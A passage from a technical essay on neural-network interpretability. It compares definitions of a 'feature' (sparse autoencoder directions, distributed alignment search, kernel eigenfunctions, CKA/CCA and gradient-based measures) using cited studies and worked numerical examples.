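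The penalty shrinks the coefficients. If a direction of length 1 is present at strength a, the SAE picks the coefficient f that minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a direction present at strength 1 gets a coefficient of 0.9. Newer designs such as TopK avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest coefficients.

The encoder is also a limited readout because it uses only a weighted sum and a threshold for each feature. In the triangle of tiger, bicycle and teapot, that readout gave half-strength scores when two features appeared together, so an SAE with those directions would rebuild those activations at half their true size.

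SAE directions usually combine many neurons, which makes it hard to trace how one feature produces another through an MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), addresses this by replacing the MLP with a sparse approximation called a transcoder. The direct effect of an earlier transcoder feature on a later one is then the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. This dot product is the same for every input. In a blind comparison, a rater found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. But the circuits describe the transcoder, so their accuracy depends on how closely it matches the MLP. This is one reason some researchers have gone back to circuits of neurons.

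### Swapping directions between inputs

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for directions that the network uses. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It starts from a guess about the algorithm, an approach that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies as "what-then-where":

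1. Write down an algorithm that solves the task, with a named intermediate variable.
2. Run the network on two inputs, a *base* and a *source*, and record a layer's activations on each.
3. Rotate both activation vectors, copy some of the rotated coordinates from the source into the base, and rotate back.
4. Let the network finish its computation, and compare the output with what the algorithm would give if its variable took the source's value.
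5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the two outputs agree more often, leaving the network's own weights alone.

The score is the share of swaps on which network and algorithm agree, called *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a linear network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. For p = 0 and q = 1, the activations are (−0.34, 0.94). For p = q = 1, they are (0.60, 1.28), with a sum of 1.88. If the first neuron represented p, copying its activation from the second case into the first would change the output to "true". But the result is (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is 1.54, so the output stays "false". If we undo the rotation before swapping, the first coordinate is exactly p. Changing it from 0 to 1 and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28),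 and the output is "true". Someone who swapped only neurons would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent p.

The main experiment used *hierarchical equality*, a task psychologists use to study relational reasoning. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three ReLU layers until it solved the task perfectly on objects it had not seen, then tried to locate those two intermediate results in the network.

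| What they swapped in the first hidden layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| best window of neighbouring neurons | 0.60 |
| neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 |
| one learned direction per relation | 0.88 |
| two learned directions per relation | 0.97 |
| eight learned directions per relation | 1.00 |

The figures for learned directions come from a network with 16 neurons per layer, and chance is about 0.5. The neurons did badly even though the layer has a ReLU, so a privileged basis wasn't enough to align these variables with individual neurons. The task doesn't require this misalignment. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a network by hand in which two neurons, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), are both zero exactly when a and b match, but training produced a different arrangement.

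This is the most direct evidence that a variable the task needs can be missing from single neurons but present and used in the layer, but it has gaps. The search covered only windows of neighbouring neurons, although their order is arbitrary and there are 12,870 ways to choose eight neurons out of 16. Sutter, Minder and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a search that built up groups one neuron at a time, and neurons still generally did worst. The test also measures control, so a neuron that failed it might still correlate with one of the relations.

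The perfect score required eight directions for each relation, which together take up the whole layer. A single vector per relation reached 0.88. The definition should arguably allow a feature to be a *subspace*, the set of all combinations of a few directions. Geiger and colleagues had to set the number of directions by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version of DAS that learns this number.

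Swaps also help show whether a direction *represents* something. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for this: the direction must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the direction must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests the first condition. A successful swap is evidence for the first two and produces an example of the third, because after the swap a network shown two identical objects answers as if they differed.

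A subspace can score perfectly and still be given the wrong label. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a BERT model that judges whether one sentence implies another, such as whether "in a taxi" implies "in a car". A 256-dimensional subspace appeared to encode the relation between the two words, with 1.00 accuracy. But a second rotation inside that subspace could swap the identity of a single word with 0.98 accuracy. The subspace therefore held the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation. The same follow-up test scored 0.51 in the equality network, so that network had computed whether the objects matched.

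### Do people understand directions better?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this with human participants in *Local vs Distributed Representations*. They chose 80 neurons across the layers of ResNet-50. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to split the layer's activations on those images into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.

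Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that barely activated it, then picked which of two new images belonged with the first nine. If the weak images were all monkeys, a participant could rule out a new image of a monkey without knowing what the strong images had in common. In the second version of the experiment, Colin and colleagues made this shortcut harder by choosing weak images from categories similar to those of the strong images where they could. The third version added synthetic images made to activate the neuron or direction.

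| Experiment | Directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| natural images | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| weak images from similar categories | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| synthetic images added | 80.0% | 74.1% |

Guessing would give 50%. Across 393 participants, accuracy was higher for directions than for neurons in every comparison, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. Removing a direction also lowered the network's score for an image more than removing a neuron did, except in the earliest block of layers.

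I would not read too much into the ablation result, because a direction spans many neurons and removing it can change far more of the layer than silencing one neuron. The behavioural result is more reliable but narrow. Colin and colleagues call the task a loose proxy for interpretability, because people can group images correctly without being able to explain the grouping. The task also shows only strongly activating images, and the experiment did not test random directions, which had looked as coherent as neurons when Szegedy and colleagues inspected top images. The experiment does establish that a modest amount of dictionary learning can turn a neuron's top images into a more uniform set.

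### Two dictionaries for the same layer

If SAEs find a network's real features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changing only the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

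In Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared between sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 features were shared. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Unlike these features, a network's neurons do not depend on which SAE is used.

The design of the SAE explains part of this. Overlap rose with longer training, fell with larger dictionaries, and was higher for the older ReLU design than for TopK. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had reported over 90% overlap for smaller ReLU dictionaries. Many unshared features also had accurate descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A feature that appears in only one dictionary may therefore be a real pattern that the other run missed. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a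 dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a list of what the model "truly" uses. This is a good reason to use SAEs as tools, but it means abandoning the idea that their learned directions define the model's features.

Dictionary size causes a similar problem. Small dictionaries miss some features. When Leask and colleagues added features from a dictionary of 1,536 directions to one of 768, those unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". Larger dictionaries also *split* features, for example by replacing one for mathematical text with several for branches of mathematics.

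Larger dictionaries can also merge features that should stay separate. Suppose a layer represents a blue square as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for blue and one for square. Using both adds 2λ to the sparsity penalty. A single "blue square" direction of length 1 reconstructs the same activations with a coefficient of √2, so it adds only about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, a large enough dictionary therefore gets a lower penalty by learning the nine combinations than by learning the six individual colours and shapes.

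Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. The direction for Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. The breakdown was partial, since the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Still, whether "Einstein" is one feature or six seems to depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

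*Absorption* is a more serious problem because it leaves gaps in features that otherwise look reliable. A dictionary may contain one feature for words beginning with L and another for "lion". Since the lion direction can include "begins with L", the sparsity penalty favours leaving the general feature off whenever "lion" appears. Someone monitoring the general feature would see it work on "lamp" and "letter" but fail on "lion" for no visible reason. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. A probe trained on labelled words has no such penalty, so its training does not favour skipping "lion". Absorption is therefore a fault in how SAEs select directions, and it does not count against directions in general.

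### What a dictionary leaves out

A dictionary's reconstruction error shrinks slowly as the dictionary grows. In Leask and colleagues' experiments, the mean squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 directions to 1.14 with 98,304. The larger dictionary had 128 times as many directions but still had 42% of the smaller one's error.

Researchers often judge this error by its effect on the model's predictions. Replacing GPT-2's activations with the largest dictionary's reconstruction recovered 98.0% of the performance lost by setting them to zero. Zeroing the activations does so much damage that the remaining 2% can still matter. If zeroing raised the loss from 3 to 13, for example, a 98% recovery would leave it at 3.2.

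Better dictionaries will presumably reduce the error further, and for many tasks the remaining error may not matter. But an auditor can't assume that the missing part is noise, since some of what the small dictionary missed was whole features like "make sure". DAS avoids this problem because a rotation loses no information, and probes avoid it because they don't reconstruct the activations. Both methods, though, find only what the researcher thought to look for.

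### Why the readout needs a limit

DAS uses only rotations, but the theory behind it, *causal abstraction*, allows any reversible map between the activations and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the map is unrestricted, then under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task can be mapped onto any network that solves it, so the test can't show which algorithm the network uses. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for every possible output, some activations would produce it.

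The first assumption lets a flexible enough map identify the exact input from the activations, like a lookup table, and compute the algorithm's variable itself. The second ensures that, after a swap, the map can always put the network in a state that gives the required answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

This has happened in experiments. Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's variable was the order of the names. The maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random, untrained weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of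 training. In the equality network, the relations had been hard to find in the third layer with a rotation, but flexible maps found them equally well in every layer.

One reply is that such maps overfit. Sutter and colleagues found that one map failed on names that were not in its training data. Testing on new inputs is therefore important, but it is not a complete check, because other maps did generalise to new examples drawn in the same way as the training data.

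The result matters for any definition of a feature, not just for DAS. If a feature is anything that some readout can recover from a layer, and different inputs always produce different activations, then every layer contains every property of its input. By this definition, the raw pixels contain the species of the animal. The product of a and b, which no weighted sum could recover, is a feature of its layer only if the readout can use two extra ReLU neurons. So the claim "this layer represents stripes" is incomplete without specifying which readouts are allowed. The neuron definition sets the strictest limit possible, reading one neuron at a time, and the direction definition relaxes it to weighted sums.

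One reason to allow only linear readouts is that each neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum, so a linear readout recovers only what one such neuron could pick up before applying its nonlinearity. Sutter and colleagues also found that the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance as the model learned the task, though the maps' accuracy was sometimes higher. This limit can still exclude real features. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in the length of a vector and its identity in the vector's direction, so no fixed direction separates the same symbol at two positions. As of 2025, they knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

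A learned direction is a better definition of a feature than a neuron for asking whether a layer holds and uses a particular quantity. It is worse for listing everything the layer represents, because the list changes with the method used to find the directions.

### Linear maps can mislead too

A linear map can also pass the swap test for the wrong reason. For example, a language model might have a neuron g that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" but doesn't affect anything later in the model. A second neuron n controls the verb: negative values produce "is" and positive values produce "are". Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both.

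These two neurons can also be described by the coordinates g and n − g, which are (−1, 0) for "man" and (1, −2) for "woman". Copying the first coordinate from "woman" into "man" and keeping the second gives (1, 0). Both g and n are then 1, and the model predicts "are". The prediction changes because raising g while holding n − g fixed also raises n, which controls the verb. The swap therefore makes it seem that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb's number, even though g has no effect on the verb.

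In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call such a combination a *parasite feature*. They proved that linear maps can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs well enough and another steers the output, and that rotations can do so under stricter conditions. In Pythia 1B, they found a map that made gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

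Their second example is a hypothesis that researchers had seriously proposed, that Llama 3.1 8B stores a "carry the one" variable when it adds numbers such as 27 and 64. If so, replacing that variable's value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. A slightly extended version of DAS found a two-dimensional subspace where such swaps worked. But the model barely needed this subspace to add. Deleting it lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random subspaces left accuracy at about 99.1%.

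Deletion isn't conclusive either, because models can compensate for missing parts. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore also compared the axis that separated the inputs with the axis that changed the output. The two axes were at right angles for gender and for carrying, but they could be aligned in the ordinary case of a plural subject taking a plural verb.

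## Can a feature be defined by correlation across inputs?

A direction describes a layer by its neurons, with one weight for each, but a layer can also be described by its inputs. For example, we can run a fixed set of photographs through the network and record one number for each, which might be high for striped animals and low for all others. On the statistical view, that pattern of variation across the photographs is the feature, regardless of which neurons carry it.

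In the animal classifier's distributed code, neuron 2's activations for a tiger, a zebra, a lion and a horse form the list (1, 1, 0, 0). *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats every neuron as such a list, and a layer as all the lists that weighted sums of its neurons can produce. Many different sets of neurons produce the same collection of lists, so this description doesn't single out the actual neurons. The collection contains infinitely many lists, and researchers have proposed several ways to choose among them as features.

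### Patterns in the similarity kernel

One way starts from the similarity kernel, which we can also write with vectors:

K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ_i h_i(x) h_i(x′) = (1/N) h(x)ᵀh(x′)

Rotating the neurons with a matrix Q leaves the kernel unchanged because QᵀQ is the identity:

(1/N) (Qh(x))ᵀ(Qh(x′)) = (1/N) h(x)ᵀQᵀQh(x′) = K(x, x′)

The features are the kernel's *eigenfunctions*. These are the patterns φ that come back unchanged, apart from a constant factor λ, when we average them against the kernel:

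E_x′[K(x, x′) φ(x′)] = λ φ(x)

The eigenvalue λ measures how strongly the layer's activity follows the pattern. Substituting the formula for K shows that φ(x) = v · h(x), where v is the average of h(x′)φ(x′) divided by Nλ. Every eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue is therefore the value of some direction, so the kernel gives a rule for choosing directions without labels or a sparsity penalty.

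For the distributed code, the eigenfunctions over tiger, zebra, lion and horse are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). The first is the same for all four animals, the second separates tigers from lions, and the third separates zebras from horses. The remaining pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of zero. No weighted sum of these neurons can separate tigers and lions from zebras and horses, because the two pairs have the same total activation.

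The rule doesn't always give a unique answer. The tiger–lion and zebra–horse patterns have equal eigenvalues, so any mixture of them is also an eigenfunction, including (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates striped animals from the others. In the extreme case of the local code, the kernel is nonzero only for two photographs of the same species, and all four eigenvalues are equal, so every pattern is an eigenfunction. Each neuron detects exactly one species, but the kernel doesn't identify species as the features.

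Researchers mostly use kernels to compare networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. Let X and Y hold the activations of two layers on the same inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each neuron's average. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

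where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two kernels match up to a constant factor. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, lists CKA among the most widely used measures of its kind.

### Directions that two networks share

If two networks trained from different random weights both contain a pattern, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run. *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) looks for such patterns by finding the weighted sum of one layer's neurons and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly across inputs:

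ρ₁ = max over a and b of corr(Xa, Yb)

It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Raghu and colleagues added a first step that keeps only enough directions to explain 99% of each layer's variance, since much of the rest is noise.

One experiment compared two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and confined a layer of 512 neurons to the directions that matched best between them. With 25 directions, the network was nearly as accurate as with the whole layer. When the leading directions were projected onto the neurons most important to them, even 100 neurons could not match the accuracy of the first 20 directions, so those directions must involve an average of at least five neurons each. This is evidence that the information two networks share can be spread over neurons, although the other baselines, random neurons and the most active ones, were easy to beat.

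Kornblith and colleagues found that CCA cannot distinguish between layers when there are too few inputs. If four neurons have linearly independent activations over four photographs, weighted sums of those activations can produce any list of four numbers. CCA therefore rates any two such layers as a perfect match, even if one has random weights. The same happens whenever both layers have as many linearly independent neurons as there are inputs, and some convolutional layers have more neurons than their training set has images. CKA avoids this problem because it ignores rotations but not arbitrary stretching.

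### Usefulness and sensitivity

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature without mentioning a network at all. A feature is any function f from inputs to numbers, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With a label y of +1 or −1, it is *ρ-useful* if

E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ

When the two labels are equally common, the left side is the correlation between the feature and the label. In the layer that spread a stripe signal over 10,000 neurons with independent noise, each neuron is 0.03-useful and their rescaled sum is 0.95-useful. The product of two units is 1-useful, even though it can't be inferred from either unit alone.

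If a feature is defined by correlation across inputs, the function that returns the correct label counts as one, whether or not any network computes it. To say what a particular classifier has learned, we also have to specify which functions it uses. Ilyas and colleagues took these to be the activations of the last hidden layer, so their account of what a classifier has learned again depends on the activations of single neurons.

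Ilyas and colleagues' main experiment concerns features that people can't see. They altered training images very slightly until a standard classifier assigned each to a different class, then relabelled the images with those classes. The new labels looked wrong to a person, but a fresh network trained on the relabelled images still classified ordinary test images well. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the new class. They call these features *non-robust* because a small deliberate change to the input can reverse their correlation with the label.

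Researchers dispute how much this explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes alterations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such bugs. Their experiment requires only that some non-robust features exist, and it shows that a pattern can predict the label and help a network classify new images without meaning anything to a person.

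Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, look at what the output is sensitive to. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes as each input coordinate changes. Their *average gradient outer product* (AGOP) combines the gradients at n training inputs:

G = (1/n) Σ_p ∇f(x_p) ∇f(x_p)ᵀ

In the average gradient outer product, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the input directions that affect the output most. For f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient is (3, 1) everywhere, so the only direction with a nonzero eigenvalue is (3, 1). The matrix is an average of sensitivities, not a correlation, but like the other definitions it depends on a set of inputs and not on how the hidden layer distributes the computation among its neurons.

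Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that training makes WᵀW in each layer, where W holds the layer's incoming weights, proportional to the average gradient outer product (AGOP) with respect to that layer's input. Rotating the neurons leaves WᵀW unchanged. On 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85 in networks with five hidden layers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove the relationship only for special training procedures, such as training one layer at a time in a large ensemble.

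### A network with exactly known features

In a deep *linear* network, which has hidden layers but no nonlinearity, we can calculate both the features and when the network learns each one. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out the theory in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

Suppose a network with one hidden layer learns about two animals. The input is (1, 0) for a canary and (0, 1) for a salmon. The outputs are a bird score and a fish score, with targets of (2, 1) for the canary and (1, 2) for the salmon. These inputs are already *whitened*, meaning that their correlation matrix is the identity. All the information about the task is then in the input-output correlation matrix, the sum of yxᵀ over the examples:

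Σ = [2 1; 1 2]

The semicolon separates the rows. A *singular value decomposition*, Σ = USVᵀ, splits a matrix into modes, each linking an input pattern to an output pattern with strength s. Here Σ turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), so the first mode has strength 3, and it contains what the two animals share. Σ turns (1, −1) into (1, −1), so the second mode has strength 1, and it contains what distinguishes them.

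The network computes W₂W₁x. If it follows the gradient of the squared error in very small steps, the weights obey

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

where the time constant τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Saxe and colleagues start each mode in its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the others, so that the modes don't interfere. Let a be the strength of the weights from a mode's input pattern to its hidden direction, and b the strength from there to its output pattern. The equations become

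τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

The product u = ab is how much of the mode the network has learned. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

To solve this, put everything containing u on one side and use 1/[u(s − u)] = (1/s)[1/u + 1/(s − u)]. Integrating from the starting value u₀ to a later value u gives

t = (τ/2s) ln[ u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u)) ]

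At half strength, u = s/2 and the formula reduces to

t = (τ/2s) ln[(s − u₀)/u₀]

With u₀ = 0.01, the mode of strength 3 is half-learned after ln(299)/6 ≈ 0.95 time constants and the mode of strength 1 after ln(99)/2 ≈ 2.30. When the network has half-learned what the animals share, it has learned only 6% of what separates them. In the meantime it overgeneralises, and the salmon's bird score, which should be 1, climbs to about 1.37 before falling. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, compare such errors to children's temporary false beliefs, such as that worms have bones.

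The individual neurons played no part in this calculation. After training, the incoming weights are W₁ = R√S Vᵀ, where R can be any rotation. Three possible outcomes with two hidden neurons are:

| Rotation R | Activations for canary | Activations for salmon |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1.22, 0.71) | (1.22, −0.71) |
| 30 degrees | (1.41, 0) | (0.71, −1.22) |
| 45 degrees | (1.37, −0.37) | (0.37, −1.37) |

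Without a rotation, neuron 1 represents the shared mode and neuron 2 the difference mode. At 30 degrees, neuron 2 looks like a salmon detector because its activation for the canary is zero. At 45 degrees, each neuron responds mainly to one animal. All three networks give the same outputs. They also have the same kernel, because in each network an animal's activation vector has a dot product of 2 with itself and 1 with the other animal's. The kernel's eigenfunctions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are the shared and difference modes, with eigenvalues in the ratio 3 to 1.

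Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of larger linear networks from different small random weights. Within each pair, the neurons responded differently, but the similarity matrices were nearly the same. In this setting, the statistical definition is clearly better than the neuron definition because it identifies what the network learns and in what order, while the neurons' labels depend on the random starting weights.

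The AGOP also gives the right directions. Summed over the two outputs, it is [5 4; 4 5], while W₁ᵀW₁ is [2 1; 1 2]. The two matrices have the same eigenvectors, but their eigenvalues are in the ratio 9 to 1 for the AGOP and 3 to 1 for W₁ᵀW₁, so the matrices aren't proportional. Yet the correlation between their entries is exactly 1. High correlations like those Radhakrishnan and colleagues report are therefore good evidence of shared directions but weaker evidence of proportionality.

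The calculation needs small initial weights and, as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes, at least as many hidden neurons as modes. A network with a smooth nonlinearity had similar learning curves on one task, but Saxe and colleagues expected this to depend on the problem. The example also makes neurons look more arbitrary than they usually are, because a ReLU layer can't rotate freely.

### The same outputs from different kernels

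A linear network can also undo changes other than rotations. For example, we can triple the difference signal between canary and salmon in the unrotated network and divide its outgoing weights by three. The outputs stay the same, but the activations become (1.22, 2.12) and (1.22, −2.12). The dot product between the animals falls from 1 to −3, so the layer now represents them as dissimilar rather than similar. The strongest eigenfunction also changes from what the animals share to what separates them.

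In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task in such networks. Apart from a few constraints, the hidden layer can take almost any form. For a task about a hierarchy of items, they found a perfect solution whose hidden representations form the shape of an elephant when plotted. The kernel was highly structured, but its structure was unrelated to the hierarchy.

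Nonlinear networks have some of the same freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, then altered its activations on 1,024 training images until the activations together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. Other changes preserve the output exactly on every possible input. For example, adding neurons with no outgoing weights can change the kernel by any amount.

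Two networks can have the same hidden representation but compute different functions if they differ only in later layers. In Braun and colleagues' simulations of linear networks, how well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on which type of solution each had reached, and less on whether the two computed the same function. A high similarity score is therefore poor evidence that two networks compute the same function.

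The kernel is still informative if something makes the network prefer one solution. Braun and colleagues tested several candidates. Good performance on new data doesn't restrict the kernel, and nor does robustness to noise in the inputs, because both depend only on the function the network computes. Robustness to noise in the *weights* does. Noise in W₂ reaches the output multiplied by the hidden activations, and noise in W₁ reaches it multiplied by W₂, so with suitably scaled noise the expected damage grows with

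‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

For the canary and salmon this sum is 8 in the original network and about 15 after stretching. All solutions that minimise it have the same kernel, which the task determines. Training from small weights and penalising large ones push networks towards similar solutions, which may be why kernels often do reflect the task. Braun and colleagues regard this as a bias of training that researchers need to justify in each case rather than assume.

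### Patterns in untrained networks

A kernel can also reflect the data without any learning. Give each of N linear neurons random weights with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For each neuron, the product (w_i · x)(w_i · x′) equals x · x′ on average, so when N is large

K(x, x′) ≈ x · x′

The untrained layer's eigenfunctions are then roughly those of the raw inputs, so if striped photographs already resemble one another pixel by pixel, the layer has a stripe feature.

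*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how easily this can mislead researchers. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistics, uncorrected for the number of brain regions tested, found regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper recommends repeating an analysis on B copies of the network with random weights and calculating

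p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

In one test, linear probes predicted whether film reviews were positive from the activations of BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the 100 copies of BERT with random layers. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. Much of that information is already in the word embeddings, and random layers preserve it.

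A third test predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the language model Pythia 160M's representations of their names. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. After passing through blocks with random weights, they explained about 38%, and the trained model's final layers explained significantly more. The random baseline separates what the trained blocks added from what the embeddings already contained. It doesn't show that the information in the embeddings was unlearned, because the test kept the trained ones.

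A trained network that does no better than a random one may still use the information, because a network can rely on a pattern that its input already supplies.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model described what activated each feature, then used the description to judge which marked words in new passages activated it. Features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence, scores fell to near chance, so the random networks' features depended on regularities in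 the text.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained models, features responded to an increasingly wide range of words in later layers, while in the random models most still responded to only one word or a few. A feature that responds only to the word "bank" is easy to describe accurately, so it gets a high accuracy score even if the network has learned nothing.

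In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but restricted the autoencoder to random or nearly random directions or activation patterns. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal autoencoders. One version was less random than it sounds, because each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any target at right angles to that point.

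The experiment on artificial data gives clearer evidence, because the researchers built the activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Three of four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the directions while explaining about 71% of the variance, and the best design found 43%. The directions they found were mostly common ones. A method that optimises for explained variance will tend to miss a rare feature, even if that feature matters a great deal when it occurs.

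### Dependence on the sample of inputs

Each of these definitions averages over inputs, so changing the input distribution can change the features of a fixed network. In the example above, the canary and salmon were equally common, and the strongest eigenfunction was (1, 1). If nine inputs in ten are canaries, it becomes roughly (1, 0.54). The network and the kernel's values have not changed, but the leading feature is no longer simply what the animals share.

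In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for sentences that strongly activated individual coordinates of BERT's final output, which they call neurons. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and often began with a date, while those from novels described characters pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases.

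In a study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, two annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a coordinate, compared with 14% of random sets, so they weren't just imagining patterns. But the patterns changed with the source of the text, and each coordinate had an average of 2.5 patterns across four sources. Random directions gave nearly the same results. The researchers attributed the changes partly to the sources occupying separate regions of BERT's activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction then come from a different region in each source, and sentences that are close together in the space tend to be about similar things.

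Testing on held-out data, the usual remedy, would not have helped if the held-out sentences also came from Quora, because they would have confirmed the pattern about songs. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, which can catch an overly narrow label if one of them includes inputs that expose it.

### Checking whether the network uses a pattern

To show that a pattern affects the output, researchers have to change the pattern and measure the result; neither baselines nor new data can show this. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this with a network that judged with 90.8% accuracy whether people in photographs wore lipstick. The AGOP highlighted the eyes. When they replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy dropped by only 3.7 percentage points. Replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance.

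The appearance of the lips presumably predicts lipstick very well, so it would be a highly useful feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. This network made little use of it and relied instead on something around the eyes that correlated with lipstick in the training photographs. Pasting new eyes into a face may also confuse a network for other reasons, but pasting in new lips is just as artificial and did little harm.

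Deleting neurons one at a time can miss a pattern that several of them carry, as it did for the six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Swapping in a neuron's value from another input can reveal that it carries a copy of the pattern. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, units A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting just one unit to zero never changes the output. But copying either unit's value from a run with X = 1 into a run with X = 0 changes the output from 0 to 1.

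## Can a feature be defined by what changes during training?

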